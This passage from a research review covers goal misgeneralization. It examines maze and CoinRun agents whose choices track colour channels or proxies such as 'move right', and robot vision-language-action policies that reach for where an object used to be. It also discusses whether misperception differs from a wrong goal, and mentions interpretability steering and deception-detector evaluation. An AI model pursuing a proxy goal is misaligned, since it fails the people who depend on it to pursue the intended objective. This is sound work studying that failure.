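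The model offers one possible explanation. Both test objects appear in the red channel, so the yellow line leads by $s+g$. Training never linked a green signal to reward, so $g$ may have been positive in some of these agents and negative in others. One hint that it was sometimes negative comes from tests in which these agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one. They reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes, so they touched the other line less often than an agent would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have perceived green and blue lines as walls, in which case they registered those lines and steered around them.

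### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can learn to solve the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied on the blue channel would make this choice, because yellow does not appear there.
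- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines.

With 1,000 levels per test, the random error in a preference is only about 1.6 percentage points, so luck in the test levels can't explain Agent-439's strong preference. Other oddities are probably luck, since a search for strange patterns among 512 agents will turn up some by chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider this cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact.

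The channels do not explain every real outlier either. Agent-1983 trained with a red line on black, yet it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. It also went efficiently to a blue line when the alternative was a green one. Its training never rewarded it for approaching blue objects.

### A larger study that points to shape

Three years later, Brown and Young (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about colour and shape in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using different mazes and objects. They trained agents on 8×8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent's image was 128×128 pixels, so each square was 16 pixels wide. The goal object was a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring.

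Twelve agents each trained on one goal object. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal object, either red or black, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a solid circle and a hollow diamond), making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the scores of two objects are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

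$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. It covers 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

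Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, but some shapes had much more influence than others. Brown and Young fitted another model that predicts scores from an agent's training goals alone. Each feature in the model has a strength, which describes how readily training on an object with that feature makes an agent pursue other objects that share it.

| Feature | Strength in the fitted model |
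|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The study includes an exception to the rule that shape beats colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature. The walls were also black, so a network couldn't use colour alone to distinguish its goal from a wall, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape instead.

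Brown and Young also found that training on one feature changes how much an agent pursues another, which they call feature confusion. In the fitted model, training on diamonds makes an agent more likely to pursue solid circles, and training on crosses makes it less likely to pursue rings. A diamond and a solid circle look similar when they are 16 pixels wide. An agent trained on diamonds may go to a circle without valuing circles, because its network may not distinguish the two shapes.

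An agent's earlier training mattered too. Agents that had first learned to reach a red object of another shape, and then trained on a red cross, valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. The fitted model gives a reason. If the current goal object has value $v$ to the agent, the size of each training update is proportional to

$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v)),$$

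where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is 0.698 in the fit. The update shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $1/\tau$, or about 1.43. If redness already gives the red cross most of that value, training has little left to add for its shape. The reward curves are consistent with this. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but sometimes did not if the new goal had a feature it already pursued.

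The same thing could happen within a single round of training. Once a network can find a yellow line by its colour, it earns nearly all the available reward, so further training does little to make it sensitive to the shape.

### When the agent reaches neither object

A forced choice leaves out the cases in which the agent takes neither option. Brown and Young ended each episode after 200 steps and recorded how often the agent had reached no object. They then treated "no object" as a third option with a score of zero.

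Suppose an agent reaches object $A$ in 60 episodes out of 100, $B$ in 10, and neither in 30. Comparing two outcomes means ignoring the third, so $A$ beats $B$ by 6 to 1, $A$ beats "no object" by 2 to 1, and "no object" beats $B$ by 3 to 1. Measured against "no object", $A$ scores $400\log_{10}2$, or about +120, and $B$ scores $-400\log_{10}3$, or about −191. A simple preference test would show that this agent chooses $A$ over $B$ 86% of the time, but not that it seldom goes to $B$.

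In Brown and Young's results, most objects resembled $B$. The scores were negative on average, so the agents typically did not pursue most objects. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

A negative score has several possible causes. The network may not register the object, may register it without pursuing it, or may steer around it as if it were a wall. The agent may also get stuck, which would be a capability failure. The scores also do not subtract accidental contacts, so the agent may reach an object fairly often without steering towards it. An invisible-object baseline would help estimate how often such contacts happen.

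Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried something similar by making both objects invisible. Some of their agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents evidently searched in a way that did not depend on seeing a goal, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not identify the method. Using random movement as the baseline would have made this search look like some ability to detect the object.

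### Why the two studies disagree

The size of the objects helps explain the original result from 2022. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a network needed fewer training examples to learn to name objects by colour than by shape. The paper explains that a single pixel is enough to identify a colour, whereas identifying a shape takes several. When an object is only one to four pixels in size, an agent can use little besides colour to identify it.

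Size can't explain why Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still tended to follow colour, because their objects were almost as large as Brown and Young's. Small objects also don't always weaken the preference for shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compared shape with texture in image networks and found that shrinking the shapes to 20% of their original size left every network with a shape bias of at least 90%. Even at that size, though, the shapes were much larger than a few pixels.

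The background is a more promising explanation. On black, a red line and a green line appear in different channels, so an agent that has learned to find one may not detect the other. Brown and Young's floor cannot have been black, because their agents had to find black objects on it. If it was white, every channel would read 255 on an empty square. A red cross would then match the floor in the red channel and appear as a dark cross in the green and blue channels. A blue cross would appear as a dark cross in the red and green channels.

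| Cross | On a black floor | On a white floor |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Bright cross in red | Dark cross in green and blue |
| Blue | Bright cross in blue | Dark cross in red and green |
| Channels in which both look the same | None | Green |

An agent that finds a red cross through the green channel would therefore respond to a blue cross in exactly the same way. It would seem to choose by shape and ignore colour, although its choice would depend on the channel, as in the earlier study. Training agents on Brown and Young's objects with a black floor and white walls would test this explanation. If it is right, those agents should generalise much less well from a shape in one colour to the same shape in another.

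The colours of the test objects also differed. A yellow gem appears in both the red and green channels, while the red and green lines each appear in only one. That may give yellow an advantage, just as more of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents went for the dish when it occupied several input channels. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each occupy one channel.

Their networks differed too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the deep network described earlier, while Brown and Young's had three convolutional layers, the first with filters 8 pixels wide, large enough to cover a good part of an object. Brown and Young note that their result agrees with earlier work on image networks, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which 15 networks with the same design all developed a strong preference for shape over colour. But the strength of that preference fluctuated considerably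 during training. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues showed that networks with similar accuracy on normal images could differ widely on images with reversed brightness, where objects keep their shape but change colour. They concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over all the agents. But in the earlier study a new seed could reverse an agent's choice, so a result for one of Brown and Young's agents, such as the one trained on a red diamond, might change if the agent were retrained.

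### What remains of "preference"

Consistent choices can come from perception alone. Suppose an agent has no favourites and simply heads for whatever its network detects most strongly. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the strengths of its responses to two objects, and suppose that it chooses in proportion to them:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{d_A}{d_A+d_B}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}},\qquad V=400\log_{10}d.$$

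This is exactly the Elo formula. An object that produces ten times the response gets 400 more points, and the scores predict new pairs perfectly, even though they measure how visible each object is to the network. Brown and Young's 89.73% therefore shows that the agents' choices are orderly, which was not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the agents could detect both objects and compared them.

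Testing each object alone would help. In the black maze, an experimenter could pair the red line with a black gem, so that only the line is visible. An agent that reaches the line in about four steps evidently registers it. If that agent later chooses a yellow gem over the line, "preference" is a fair description. If the agent instead takes as long as it does in an empty maze, it may never have registered the line, so choosing the yellow gem is no evidence of a preference.

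By this standard, some of the reported preferences look more real than others. Agent-8894 probably had a real preference, since it went to red lines even when a yellow gem was available. The agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem probably had one too. If they used the green channel, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe, they could see both objects equally brightly, so only shape and size could have determined the choice. The colour channel determined which objects an agent could choose between, and shape then helped decide between them. An agent that relied on green and chose the yellow gem over a red line showed no such preference, because it could not see the red line.

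Even when agents respond to both objects, a label such as "prefers colour" may be too simple. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals and often chose among them inexplicably. In the maze, an agent may follow colour against one background and shape against another without any change to its network.

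## Robots and other agents built on pretrained vision models

The CoinRun and maze agents learned to see from scratch, with reward as their only training signal. Many current robot policies start with pretrained vision. A vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from large collections of images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. It then learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Despite this pretraining, when a tin of soup was moved in tests from 2025 and 2026, many of these robots reached smoothly for the place where it used to be.

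These policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so the object named in the instruction serves as the goal object. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Policies often succeed on more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks and moves the objects by amounts too small to notice, so a robot could score highly without looking for the object in the instruction.

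### Changing one thing at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the task at a time. The table gives success rates, in percent, for four of the policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera angle | Arm's starting posture | Wording of instruction | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
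| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |

Some of the robustness to lighting changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes.

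The layout column combines episodes with added clutter and episodes in which the target was moved. For five of the ten policies, clutter made little difference, but moving the target greatly reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned the targets' usual positions instead of learning to identify them.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. When they moved the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The policies did better when an object changed colour, texture or size, but an arm that goes to the object's usual place would succeed anyway, just as a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level would reach a recoloured coin there. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) provides separate controls for an object's colour, texture, size and starting pose, so an experimenter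 could vary appearance and position separately or together.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a change of position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six policies on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO and recorded which object the gripper first closed on. With LIBERO-Plus's layout changes, π0 first closed on the right object in 90.4% of episodes. It never did so in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, where the requested object swaps places with another.

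Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The best policy in the original comparison succeeded on 69.6% of the benchmark's tasks, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and about 85.7% for π0.5. Success rates still fall sharply on harder tests. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies under 22 kinds of change, and every policy's average success rate fell by 25 to 42 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the best of them, fell from 97.2% to 71.2%. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when only the wording changed, but 63.8% of the time in the category that includes moved objects.

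Averages like these can hide one policy's near-total failure. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven policies kept an average of 46% of their normal success when the images had motion blur, but individual policies ranged from 2% to 69%.

### Reaching for the old place or the wrong object

Success rates don't show what a robot did when it failed. Zhou and colleagues describe a task in which the robot must pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm grasped at the empty space where the dressing usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still picked up the dressing, with almost the same movement as before. They took this as evidence that the policies had memorized movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which has several of the same authors,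 describes the same three patterns but cautions that they do not by themselves establish memorization.

Zhang and colleagues counted such reaches in five tasks from the Object suite. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. That object had stood somewhere else in the task that trained the robot to reach for it, so the robot could reach for the scene's usual target, the requested object's old place, or the requested object itself.

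| Policy | Object moved: closes at its old place | Object moved: closes on the object | New request: goes to the scene's usual target | New request: goes to the requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
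| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

Five of the policies look the same in the first test but differ in the second. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the new request and chose their destination based on the scene. The three π policies responded to the request, but they went to where the named object had been in training. Only π0.5 closed on the newly requested object, in 2 of 200 episodes.

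The training data did little to prevent this. In the Object suite, the requested object was always in one of only two places, much as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour on real robots. When asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, π0.5 still went for the original target in 80.8% of attempts, and another policy, GR00T N1.7, did so in 94.2%.

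In simulation, their π0.5 went for the original target 86.5% of the time, which seems to contradict the 18% in the table. Part of the difference may come from the suite's two training places. If the newly requested object once stood where the original target stands now, a robot that goes to that old place will pick up the original target. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of objects that avoid this overlap. The overlap probably can't explain the whole gap, and the two groups may also have used differently trained versions of π0.5.

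### Three readings of the same reach

A robot that reaches for an object's old location after the object has moved may have failed to recognize the object. It may instead be replaying a learned movement, or steering towards the old location as a proxy goal. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that a robot falls back on the familiar location when it fails to recognize its target.

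| Control | Does not recognize the object | Replays a movement | Pursues the old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the object with another | Old place | Old place | Old place |
| Remove the object | Old place | Old place | Old place |
| Start the arm in a new posture | Could do either | Misses the old place | Old place |
| Look inside the network for the object's new position | Absent | May be present | May be present |

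The two most striking demonstrations, swapping the object and removing it, show that the robot doesn't reliably check for the object before it reaches, but they don't distinguish between the three readings.

Removing a robot's instruction tests whether the scene or the wording selects its movement. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT. Without instructions, the policy still succeeded 98.2% of the time in the Object suite, but only 10.0% in the Goal suite, where every task takes place in the same scene. The policy can therefore use language when the scene doesn't reveal the task. Neither result shows whether it would recognize an object that had been moved.

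Starting the arm in a new posture could help show whether a robot is replaying a motion or steering towards a place, because a robot that steers towards a place should get there from any starting posture. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, which favors replay. But a new posture also changes what the wrist camera sees, and a success rate doesn't show where the gripper went. A cleaner experiment would remove the object, start the arm in several postures, and record where the gripper closes.

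*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) offers more direct evidence of replay. The researchers ran a robot on one task while replacing activity in its action network with activity from another. The arm moved to where the other task's objects would have been. The paper concludes that the activity stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than an idea such as "pick up the cup". However, the researchers replaced the activity late in the network, for every action and at every step. This came close to dictating the movement, and an earlier layer might still represent the cup.

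Zhang and colleagues moved objects different distances and left their old places empty. π0-FAST reached 80% of the objects moved less than 20 cm, 50% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 3% of those moved farther. A fixed movement would have missed most of the objects in the first group, so pure replay can't explain everything either. The researchers suggest that the instruction triggers a familiar movement and the robot then uses vision to adjust it near the end. If so, a robot can pass a test that moves an object a few centimetres by making that final adjustment, without having located the object beforehand.

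Removing the competing object is a more informative control than removing the requested one. Fang and colleagues tested three policies by requesting an object that had appeared only in the background during training. The robots touched it in 39.0% of episodes. When the researchers removed the usual target, that figure rose to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. So in many of the original failures, the robot could probably have found the requested object but went for the familiar one instead. Some of the extra contacts may be accidental, since an arm with nothing familiar to grasp has more time to bump into other objects.

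### Asking the robot where the object is

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a vision-language model can answer questions, so an experimenter could show it the camera image from just before a bad reach and ask, "Where is the soup?" The experimenter should also ask about images without soup, because a model that relies on the soup's usual location would give that location for those images too.

If the answer is correct whenever the soup is moved, the part of the system that produced it detects the soup, but a different part may move the arm. In π0.5, a large vision-language network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, called the action expert, uses information from it to generate movements. The answer and the arm's movements come from different outputs, which can draw on different information.

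The answer also depends on which version of the model is questioned. π0 and π0.5 are robot models built from a vision-language model called PaliGemma. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, which determines how much each part of a model's input draws on the other parts. When they moved a wine bottle, attention from the word for the bottle followed it to its new position in PaliGemma and π0.5, but not in π0. Asking PaliGemma about the bottle could therefore give a correct answer even though π0 had lost the ability to track it during robot training.

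A wrong answer can also be misleading, because robot training can weaken a model's ability to answer questions. The model might recognize the soup and still answer incorrectly.

Other work also finds a gap between visual understanding and control. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that visual features trained for understanding images differ from those needed to move a robot, even when the images are real photographs. *STAR* (2026) reports that hiding the relevant part of the image strongly affected action-producing activity in the middle layers, but the effect weakened in the late layers.

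Probes can mislead in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues' probes accurately recovered which object a robot had been asked for, even though the robots seldom went to the requested object. Because the instruction named the object, the probes showed that the network retained the request, but not that it had found the object in the image.

### A robot that locates the object but goes elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 uses what it registers. Its instruction can influence the arm by two routes. In one, the parts of the network that represent the image read the object's name, and the action expert then reads from those parts. In the other, the action expert reads the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn, keeping the image and instruction the same, and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object. They excluded cases where the object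 was in another familiar place.

| Routes blocked | Closes on the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The route through the image evidently helps π0.5 reach the moved object, while the direct route pulls the arm back to the old place. π0.5 therefore registers the object and uses that information, but a learned association between the object's name and a place often outweighs it. In familiar scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary training would have done little to expose the conflict.

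For π0, neither cut produced any reaches that counted. Together with its attention patterns, this suggests that π0 often fails to locate the moved object. Two robots can therefore make the same mistaken reach for different reasons.

The researchers also used the two routes to correct the robot. Let $v$ be the network's prediction of how to adjust the planned movement, $v_g$ the part of it that depends on the image reading the object's name, and $v_d$ the part that depends on the direct route. They replaced $v$ with

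$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

This strengthens the first influence and removes the second, without retraining. In LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. For milk, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50.

The correction did not help when the instruction named barbecue sauce. π0.5's attention showed little preference for the sauce, so the correction had no reliable signal to strengthen. The same policy may reach for the wrong object in one case because it fails to recognize the target, and in another because a habit overrides the instruction.

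### Visual errors in strong general models

The question-and-answer check would not be fully reliable even with a more capable model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

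That figure is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for the best five fell to 85.8%. To check whether a robot's vision component registers the soup, an experimenter should therefore ask several times, varying the wording and the soup's position.

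## Whether failing to represent the object is itself a wrong goal

When Langosco and colleagues introduced goal misgeneralization, their opening example was an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in its new position and so travels skilfully to the wrong place. They thus treated failing to recognize the coin as an example of having a wrong goal, rather than as a competing explanation.

In the same paper, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. Recognizing a coin fits neither description well. An agent that fails to recognize a coin on a ledge may still jump perfectly, so it still understands how the game works. It may also go straight to any coin it does recognize, so it is not clear that it has misunderstood the reward.

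Langosco and colleagues use an agent whose images have the wrong contrast as an example of a capability failure. Like the agent that misses only the coin, it can't read the image properly, but it also loses its skill, which the other agent keeps.

### Judging by behaviour alone

If behaviour defines an agent's goal, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong place has the wrong goal, whatever the cause. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" in this sense, for behaviour that optimizes something. *Goal Misgeneralization* likewise doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue one. But it does require the agent to be capable of the intended goal, so perception still matters, because an agent that can't recognize the object may not be capable of that goal.

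The best argument for this position is that it lets us predict the agent's behavior without knowing what happens inside the network. If we describe the CoinRun agent as trying to go right, we can predict most of its next thousand runs. The description fails only when someone changes what the agent can recognize, for example by drawing a section of wall beside the coin.

A second argument is that an agent's choices may not reveal where recognition ends and preference begins. Brown and Young define preference by which object an agent reaches first. In their model, an object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi\cdot Sw$. The vector $w$ holds ten numbers that represent what training has taught the agent to value, and the matrix $S$ represents how readily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. For any invertible matrix $A$,

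$$\phi\cdot Sw=\phi\cdot (SA)(A^{-1}w).$$

So a different account of what the network confuses, paired with a different account of what it values, can predict exactly the same choices.

This is true of a single finished agent, but Brown and Young fitted one $S$ to 298 agents with different training histories, which narrows the possibilities. In their model, training on one object raises the value of another according to how similarly the network represents them, as measured by $SS^{\top}$. Most choices of $A$ would change that measure and therefore the predicted effects of training. An experimenter who controls the training can therefore learn more about the split than someone who only observes the finished agent.

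### The right goal with a wrong belief

A commuter who walks to the usual platform when the train is leaving from another still wants to catch the train. By the same reasoning, an agent that would go to the coin if it recognized the coin has the right goal and a wrong belief. Unlike the behavioural description, this one lets us predict what the agent will do once it recognizes the coin.

The difficulty is finding out which beliefs and goals an agent has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its beliefs from its actions, but if its beliefs and desires are both unknown, many combinations of the two fit its actions.

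The medical example in Bellot and colleagues illustrates how much the second unknown matters. The observer wants to know how much better the AI expects the second treatment to be than the first, on a scale from −1 to 1, once another drug has fixed every patient's blood pressure. If the observer knows that the AI pursues the measured health outcome, the training data imply that this difference is at least −0.4. If the observer knows instead that the AI pursues its own notion of health, which is met at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the lower bound drops to −0.64. If the observer knows of no link between the two notions, the bound drops to −1, and the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the training data.

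An agent's further behaviour can sometimes help show whether it failed to recognize an object or pursued the wrong goal. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the language model Gopher had to evaluate sums, asking the user for the value of any unknown letter. Its prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked what 6 was before answering. If it had mistaken the number for an unknown, it should also have asked about the 2, but it didn't. When the sum was −1 + g, it asked only about g. The model could evidently tell numbers from letters, so the paper's explanation, that it had learned to ask at least one question before answering, is more convincing.

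Some agents have separate parts for recognizing a situation and for evaluating it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state from images, another predicts how actions will change the state, and the last predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet uses them to compare many possible sequences of actions. In an agent like this, failing to recognize a coin would be an error in the state estimate, while overvaluing the end of the level would be an error in the reward model. The CoinRun agent has no such division, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent networks of its kind plan towards goals.

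### Is channel 55 a belief or a motivation?

Researchers argued over this distinction in the comments on Mini and colleagues' account of the maze-solving mouse. The account described channel 55, whose positive values follow the cheese around the maze, as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese was, since moving the cheese changes the channel and should change the mouse's belief rather than its motivation.

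Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, and that each seems to make the mouse more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer thought of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to its own conditional pursuit of cheese. The steering experiments give this some support. Raising a value in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but channel 42 behaved very differently and seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels were interchangeable records of one belief, we would expect their effects to be more alike.

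Another reply took a reductive view, on which "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some place, and that place tracks the cheese if there is any. On this view, you change the mouse's motivation if you change where it "thinks" the cheese is. The reply argued that a motivation must ultimately consist of things that are not motivations, so a channel can be part of one even if it only encodes where the cheese is.

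The reader agreed that motivation reduces to simpler operations, but argued that editing a belief would not reliably control the behavior of a smarter agent with complicated plans. The reader wanted to keep the word "values" for whatever parts, if any, would allow that kind of control. The response was that the researchers did not expect to steer advanced AI this way and were mainly interested in how motivations form.

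The reductive view is persuasive about what motivations are made of, but failing to recognize an object is still different from having the wrong goal. Grietzer describes a gate that detects cheese and a computation behind it that favours going to the cheese, and either could fail while the other still worked.

Another reader suggested a way to find the boundary between decoding the image and planning moves. Deleting the cheese from the pixels hides it from the mouse. Subtracting the cheese's effect from a later layer should also hide it, provided that the layers up to that point only decode the image. The layer where the subtraction stops hiding the cheese would then be where the mouse starts planning. The experiment is sensible, but a network trained as a whole may decode and plan in the same layers.

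### Restoring recognition

The belief-and-goal view suggests a test: restore the network's recognition of the object, change nothing else, and see whether the agent goes to it.

Suppose an agent learned to collect yellow coins reliably in training, where they appeared all over its levels, but now runs past a red coin on a ledge. The experimenter can recolor the coin yellow in a copy of the frame, record the coin filter's response, and insert that response while the network processes the original frame. If the agent then jumps to the ledge, the rest of the network could already direct the agent to the coin and lacked only the filter's signal. With the invented numbers used earlier for such a ledge, inserting the response would raise the probability of jumping from 38% to 88%.

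Even in this case, an agent that had learned to pursue yellow things would also jump, because it responds to the inserted signal. If the network uses a single feature for "coin" and "yellow", the test can show that the agent still pursues its goal, but not whether that goal is coins or yellow things.

The mouse trained with cheese in a 5×5 region is a different case. Its network usually registers the cheese it leaves behind, so there is little recognition to restore, and forcing a stronger signal often fails to steer the mouse. An offhand estimate in the comments was that editing about 11 values steered it to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

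An experiment described earlier, from *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, did the reverse, leaving the cheese signal alone and silencing a channel that pushes the mouse upwards. In 15.7% of the 1,000 mazes, the mouse now reached cheese that it had previously missed, and in 3.5% it missed cheese that it had previously reached. This is consistent with the mouse seeking both the cheese and the corner, although discouraging upward moves in some other way might also have helped it reach the cheese. The post offers a "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to seek cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had gone.

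An agent that never needed to represent the object is much harder to classify. Take the mouse whose cheese always lay in the same corner square. It could earn full reward by going to that square, and a comment on Mini and colleagues' account concludes that this is what it learned. Suppose its network barely responds to cheese anywhere else. The experimenter could try to restore recognition in three ways:

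- Copy the network's response to cheese in the corner. In training, that response always occurred together with the corner, so later layers may treat it as a sign of the corner. They may also have no trained weights for it elsewhere.
- Add a new signal that tracks the cheese. If the channel carrying it was silent throughout training, the weights that read it still have their random starting values. Roughly half of such networks might turn towards the cheese and half away from it, for reasons unrelated to reward.
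- Train the later layers to use the new signal. This could make the mouse seek cheese, but the experimenter would have given it the goal that the test was supposed to find.

None of these simply restores recognition, because the mouse had no working recognition to restore. It did not lose track of something it was seeking or pass over the cheese for something it preferred.

CoinRun may be a similar case. In the early report on the experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a proxy in the space of actions, one that no simple feature of the image could have identified. An agent can follow that proxy without any belief about where the coin is, so there is no wrong belief to correct. But at least one CoinRun network did respond to coins in training, so researchers could still try the test on it.

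| Case | If the experimenter restores the signal | Judged by behaviour | Judged by belief and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new colour hides the coin | The agent goes to it | Wrong goal | Right goal, wrong belief |
| The network never needed to represent the object | It depends on which signal the experimenter adds | Wrong goal | Unclear |
| The network registers the object and the agent passes it | There is little to restore | Wrong goal | Wrong or competing goal |

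For the middle row, "wrong goal" seems the better label. The agent never learned to seek the object in training, so better recognition alone would not make it do so. In this case, failing to represent the object is part of how the network came to have the wrong goal, rather than an alternative to having one.

### Matching the repair to the failure

If an agent can no longer recognize the coin, the natural fix is to train it on coins in many colours, sizes and lighting conditions. The evidence for this is indirect but encouraging. In the simulated houses described earlier, varying the colours and brightness of the training images made agents less likely to fail when a different model replaced the goal object.

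The same repair would not fix an agent that runs to the end of the level. If every coin is still there, running right earns full reward whatever colour the coins are. Correcting a proxy goal requires training on levels that separate it from the goal object, such as levels with coins on ledges along the way.

Repairing the wrong part of an agent can make its behaviour worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. Improving the model of the world would normally reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, better recognition of saws would help a CoinRun agent reach the empty end of the level more often.

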